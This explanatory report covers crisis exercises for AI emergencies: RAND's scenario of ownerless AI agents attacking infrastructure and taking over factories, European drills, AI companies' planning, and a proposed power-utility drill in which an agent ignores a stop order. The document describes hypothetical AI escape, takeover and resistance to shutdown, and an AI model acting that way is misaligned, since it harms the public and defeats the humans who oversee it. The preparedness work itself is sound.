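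In the first of two turns, a cyberattack has hit self-driving vehicles, drones, robots, and water and power systems across the United States, killing 26 people in Los Angeles. Other countries report similar attacks, and nobody knows who is responsible. In the second turn, a week later, investigators have traced the attack to AI agents that nobody controls. The agents do not communicate, and nobody knows their goals. They are spreading through computer systems worldwide and have started taking over factories.

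The participants' response in the first turn depended on whom they suspected. If China had launched the attack, they considered it an act of war and wanted to deter China from moving against Taiwan. If terrorists had done it, they wanted a broad coalition that included China. If a rogue AI agent had caused it, they wanted China's help immediately to lock down networks. The United States could hardly mobilize against China while asking for its close cooperation.

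Participants therefore looked for steps that made sense whoever was responsible. They suggested strengthening the defenses of critical infrastructure and military communications, isolating data centers that might be compromised, and planning how to neutralize dangerous robots and vehicles.

In the second turn, all four groups wanted to attack the agents but did not know how. Their ideas ranged from isolating one infected data center to using electromagnetic pulse weapons. Two groups also discussed what to ask of the public, but did not reach agreement. Some participants thought civilians might have to destroy dangerous devices, while others objected that this could wreck equipment needed to end the crisis. Smith and colleagues combine the four discussions and don't record what each group finally recommended to the president, so it is unclear which options any group would have ordered or ruled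 out.

They do describe in detail what the participants could not establish, and what participants wanted someone to prepare as a result:

| What participants could not establish | Why it mattered | What they wanted beforehand |
|---|---|---|
| Who launched the attack, and whether it was deliberate | The best responses to different attackers excluded one another | People who can quickly analyze AI systems and trace an attack, perhaps with help from AI companies |
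| Whether more attacks would follow | Uncertainty pushed them toward more aggressive and disruptive measures | Rapid analysis of the weakness the attackers had used |
| Which systems to shut down, and whether anyone could | They doubted that a nationwide shutdown was possible | A list of vulnerable infrastructure, physical shutdown switches, and arrangements with manufacturers |
| What harm their own emergency measures would do | Any large shutdown would hurt the public | Estimates of side effects, and backups for finance, food and health care |
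| How the public would react | People might panic or take matters into their own hands | Ways to follow public opinion, and prepared messages |
| What the agents wanted | They had no basis for negotiating or predicting the next move | Research on a rogue agent's motives, and rules for dealing with one |

The participants also wanted ways to deter other countries from exploiting the crisis, a plan for continuing to develop AI for cyberdefense, and quick ways to coordinate with other governments. All four groups wanted a private channel to China for discussing a rogue AI agent. Washington announced a similar channel in 2026, although there is no evidence that the exercise led to it.

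One of the most useful results came from just one of the four groups, which realized that agents this widespread would probably have compromised the telephone and data networks too, so the government would need another secure way to communicate. All four groups had recommended responses that required large-scale coordination with companies and other countries. If the other three assumed that ordinary networks would still work, their plans relied on networks that the agents had probably compromised.

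### How much the scenario decided

The organizers hid the attacker's identity in the first turn, so participants unsurprisingly wanted to know it. The July 2026 incident gives this finding some independent support, because Hugging Face could tell that AI agents had broken in but not whose they were.

Many participants also thought that an effective response to a rogue agent might be nearly impossible. This conclusion depends more on the scenario. Participants learned about the agents only after the agents had spread around the world, so nobody could respond to a known AI threat while it was still on a few machines.

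British pandemic planners made a similar choice before COVID-19. Their 2011 strategy assumed a flu pandemic in which half the population would have symptoms and 2.5 percent of those people would die without effective treatment. The UK Covid-19 Inquiry's *Module 1 Full Report* (2024) calculates that this meant up to 837,500 deaths in a population of 67 million. Officials who called the country well prepared meant that it should be able to manage that many deaths, not that it could prevent them. The inquiry criticized the strategy for neglecting prevention and for considering only one type of pandemic. It recommended that planners assess a wider range of scenarios instead of a single worst case. AI exercises could do this by starting some runs with one affected machine and others with thousands.

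The roles also limited the results. Everyone at RAND's table played a government official, so the exercise could not test whether an AI developer would answer the phone or whether a robot manufacturer would refuse to disable its products. Nobody played the agents, and the organizers had written the second turn in advance, so the agents couldn't react to what participants did in the first. Having a person play the agents would better test a plan for an adversarial system, because that person could read the government's plan and look for a way around it.

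Four runs are enough to find common problems but can easily miss rare ones. A problem that comes up in half of all groups has a 94 percent chance of appearing at least once in four runs (1 − 0.5⁴), while one that comes up in one group in ten has only a 34 percent chance. Even if a problem appears in all four runs, we can conclude with 95 percent confidence only that it would affect at least 47 percent of similar groups (0.47⁴ ≈ 0.05).

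Participants' ideas also need testing outside the exercise. Michael Vermeer, who helped write the after-action report, examined the electromagnetic pulse in the separate study described earlier and concluded that it might not be viable. A group under pressure may well choose a measure that would not work technically, and participants cannot find this out during a tabletop exercise.

Smith and colleagues planned to repeat the scenario with some of the missing tools in place, such as the ability to trace the attack quickly. Comparing those runs with the first four would help show which tools change people's decisions. RAND says in *"Day After" AGI Games* that its center has run hundreds of simulations of crises involving advanced AI.

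### Evidence from neighboring scenarios

Government exercises on AI have more often featured human attackers. CISA held its first AI exercise with private companies in 2024, and more than 50 experts spent four hours on a simulated cyberattack involving an AI-enabled system, SecurityWeek reported. Such an exercise tests whether companies and officials can share information, but not how they would respond to an AI agent acting without human direction.

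In the exercises that Shamir and colleagues ran for senior officials in Germany, the Netherlands and France, the threat also came from criminals, who were using a fictional AI model called FlowGPT for cyberattacks. Two results are still relevant to a loss of control. The officials had no agreed threshold for a national crisis, so they spent time debating what they faced instead of responding. They also had no baseline assessment of how exposed their infrastructure was, so they could not decide what to protect first.

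In the second turn, a rival model appeared that was just as capable, had few safeguards, and was free for anyone to download. As in a full escape, the government could no longer end the problem by putting pressure on one company. Even in the first turn, acting against FlowGPT's developer was awkward because the government had publicly funded it and would have had to admit its own mistake.

The European officials and the American participants asked for similar things: technical experts of their own, a list of vulnerable systems, and ways to reach other governments quickly. But RAND helped design both exercises and used the same two-turn format, so their agreement is weaker evidence than it would be if the exercises had been designed independently.

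### What AI companies rehearse

Much less is public about exercises at AI companies. *AI companies plot "day after" scenarios for public revolt* (Curi, October 9, 2026) reported that top executives at OpenAI, Anthropic and other companies were privately working through what would happen after a catastrophic AI event. They expected a large cyberattack that cut off banking, the internet, or even power and water. They worried most about the political reaction. They assumed Democrats would gain power in the midterm elections and move quickly to shut down AI, and their planning focused mainly on educating members of Congress.

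An OpenAI spokesperson said the company holds preparedness exercises on a range of scenarios, and that the scenarios "are not treated as inevitable". Anthropic declined to comment. But many people in the industry told Curi they expected a major event within six to 12 months.

Educating legislators has some value, though it wouldn't help a hospital whose agent has stopped obeying commands. Congress might write a shutdown law within days of a disaster, and the law would be better if members already knew what a shutdown could and couldn't stop. The companies also have a strong interest in that law, and Curi reports that they want to shape it.

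The companies may well hold technical drills that Curi did not hear about. To show that they are prepared, they could publish how long the person on duty took to pause an agent, how many copies of the model staff failed to find, and how many of the emergency contact numbers worked. For now, the July 2026 incident is better evidence of how OpenAI responds than anything the company has said about its exercises.

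### Do organizations act on the lessons?

In 2016, the British government spent three days rehearsing a severe flu pandemic in Exercise Cygnus. The final report concluded that the country's preparedness was "not currently sufficient" for the extreme demands of such a pandemic. This was more than three years before COVID-19 arrived. According to Peters, in *Lloyd*, an article in a local government magazine, the Covid-19 Inquiry heard that the government had kept the lessons secret from local authorities. NHS Providers (2024), which represents health service organizations in England, lists a failure to learn fully from past exercises and outbreaks among the inquiry's findings.

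The inquiry recommended holding regular UK-wide pandemic exercises and publishing their findings. The UK Government (2025) issued progress updates on both recommendations in June 2025, almost a year later.

The electricity industry has a better record, at least in running the exercise. Reports on earlier GridEx exercises had recommended involving more small and medium-sized utilities and more Canadian organizations. SecurityWeek reported that participation by those utilities rose 70 percent in the November 2025 exercise, and that Canadian participation also increased.

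It is harder to tell whether the industry would now handle an emergency better. After the previous exercise, executives recommended ways to keep voice and data communications working in a crisis. Some participants had already begun to put the exercise's lessons into practice, according to Daily Energy Insider. Yet the organizers of the 2025 exercise again recommended better communication, this time between the coordinators who oversee the grid and the industry's leadership council, according to ThreatBeat's *Energy under threat, NERC says*. The industry may have made slow progress, or the new scenario may have exposed a different weakness.

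None of this evidence measures how much exercises improve a real response. A good study would compare organizations that rehearsed with others that did not when the same emergency hit both. Even then, the ones that rehearsed might do better because they were more careful to begin with. The British and American cases do support the more modest conclusion that finding a weakness is often easier than getting the responsible people to fix it.

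Publishing the lessons could help, but an AI agent, unlike a flu virus, could read them. Organizers could publish the general lesson, such as that authorization is slow at night, and give the details on paper to everyone who has to act on them. Withholding even the general lesson, as the British government did with local authorities, leaves the people who have to act unprepared.

### An exercise for an electricity operator

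Suppose a company supplies electricity to 400,000 customers, including hospitals, and uses an AI agent to match supply with demand. The invented exercise below would take about three hours and would test whether staff can keep essential services powered without the agent.

The participants are the night supervisor, the head of operations, the head of IT and the person who deals with the public. Someone from the hospitals and someone from the agent's supplier play themselves. Another person, who knows the company's written plan, plays the agent and may change events between one piece of new information and the next. Participants may not use anything the scenario presumes lost, including the agent, any software it can alter, and the office chat system.

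| Time in the scenario | New information | Decision | What counts as failing |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2:10 a.m. | The supplier telephones. The agent has ignored an order to stop, and nobody knows what it has changed. | Whether to disconnect it now | The decision takes more than ten minutes, or staff try to disconnect the agent through an account it controls |
| 3:00 a.m. | The control-room screens look normal, but the hospitals call to report that they are on generators. A chat message from the head of operations blames a faulty sensor. | Whether to distrust the screens and run substations by hand | Someone acts on the message without calling the sender, or nobody knows which substations come first |
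| 11:00 a.m. | The supplier reports that the agent is gone. Staff working by hand will be 150 megawatts short from 2 p.m. to 8 p.m., and the governor wants no more power cuts. | Whether to reconnect the agent or cut power to customers in turn | Staff reconnect it on the supplier's word alone, or the cuts reach the hospitals or water pumps |

The first decision tests whether the night supervisor has the authority to disconnect the agent without waking anyone, as they should. Organizers should also run the exercise with a false alarm, so participants don't learn that disconnecting is always right. A team passes if it makes a reasonable decision in time, even if the alarm turns out to be false.

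At 3 a.m. the company has to choose which substations to run by hand. If it has 60 substations and 22 people qualified to run one, it can staff just over a third of them at once. A priority list that puts the hospitals first but omits the pumping station that supplies their water would fail, and the hospitals' representative might be the only person in the room who notices.

The third decision is harder because reconnecting the agent would please almost everyone that afternoon. Suppose total demand is 1,000 megawatts and essential services use 250 of them. The other customers must give up 150 of their 750 megawatts, or 20 percent. If the company rotates the cuts evenly over six hours, each of those customers loses power for 72 minutes. The outages are unpleasant, and dangerous for anyone who relies on medical equipment at home, so the company also needs a list of those people. But rotating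 the cuts gives the head of operations a realistic alternative to reconnecting an agent that nobody has checked.

Observers need to be able to mark each criterion as met or not met and record the time. *Building Resilience in Immature Organisations Against Cyber Crises Through Immersive Training* (2026) gives suitable criteria for a cyber crisis. Participants should identify which activities the incident affects and which outside organizations they need, agree on a plan to continue essential work, and define the signs that would let them return to normal.

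Afterwards, the company should make one named person responsible for fixing each failure by a deadline, then retest it. If the first decision took 25 minutes because the supervisor was waiting for a manager, the fix might be a signed page authorizing the supervisor to act alone. A month later, someone could call the night shift without warning and ask the supervisor to disconnect a test copy of the agent within ten minutes.
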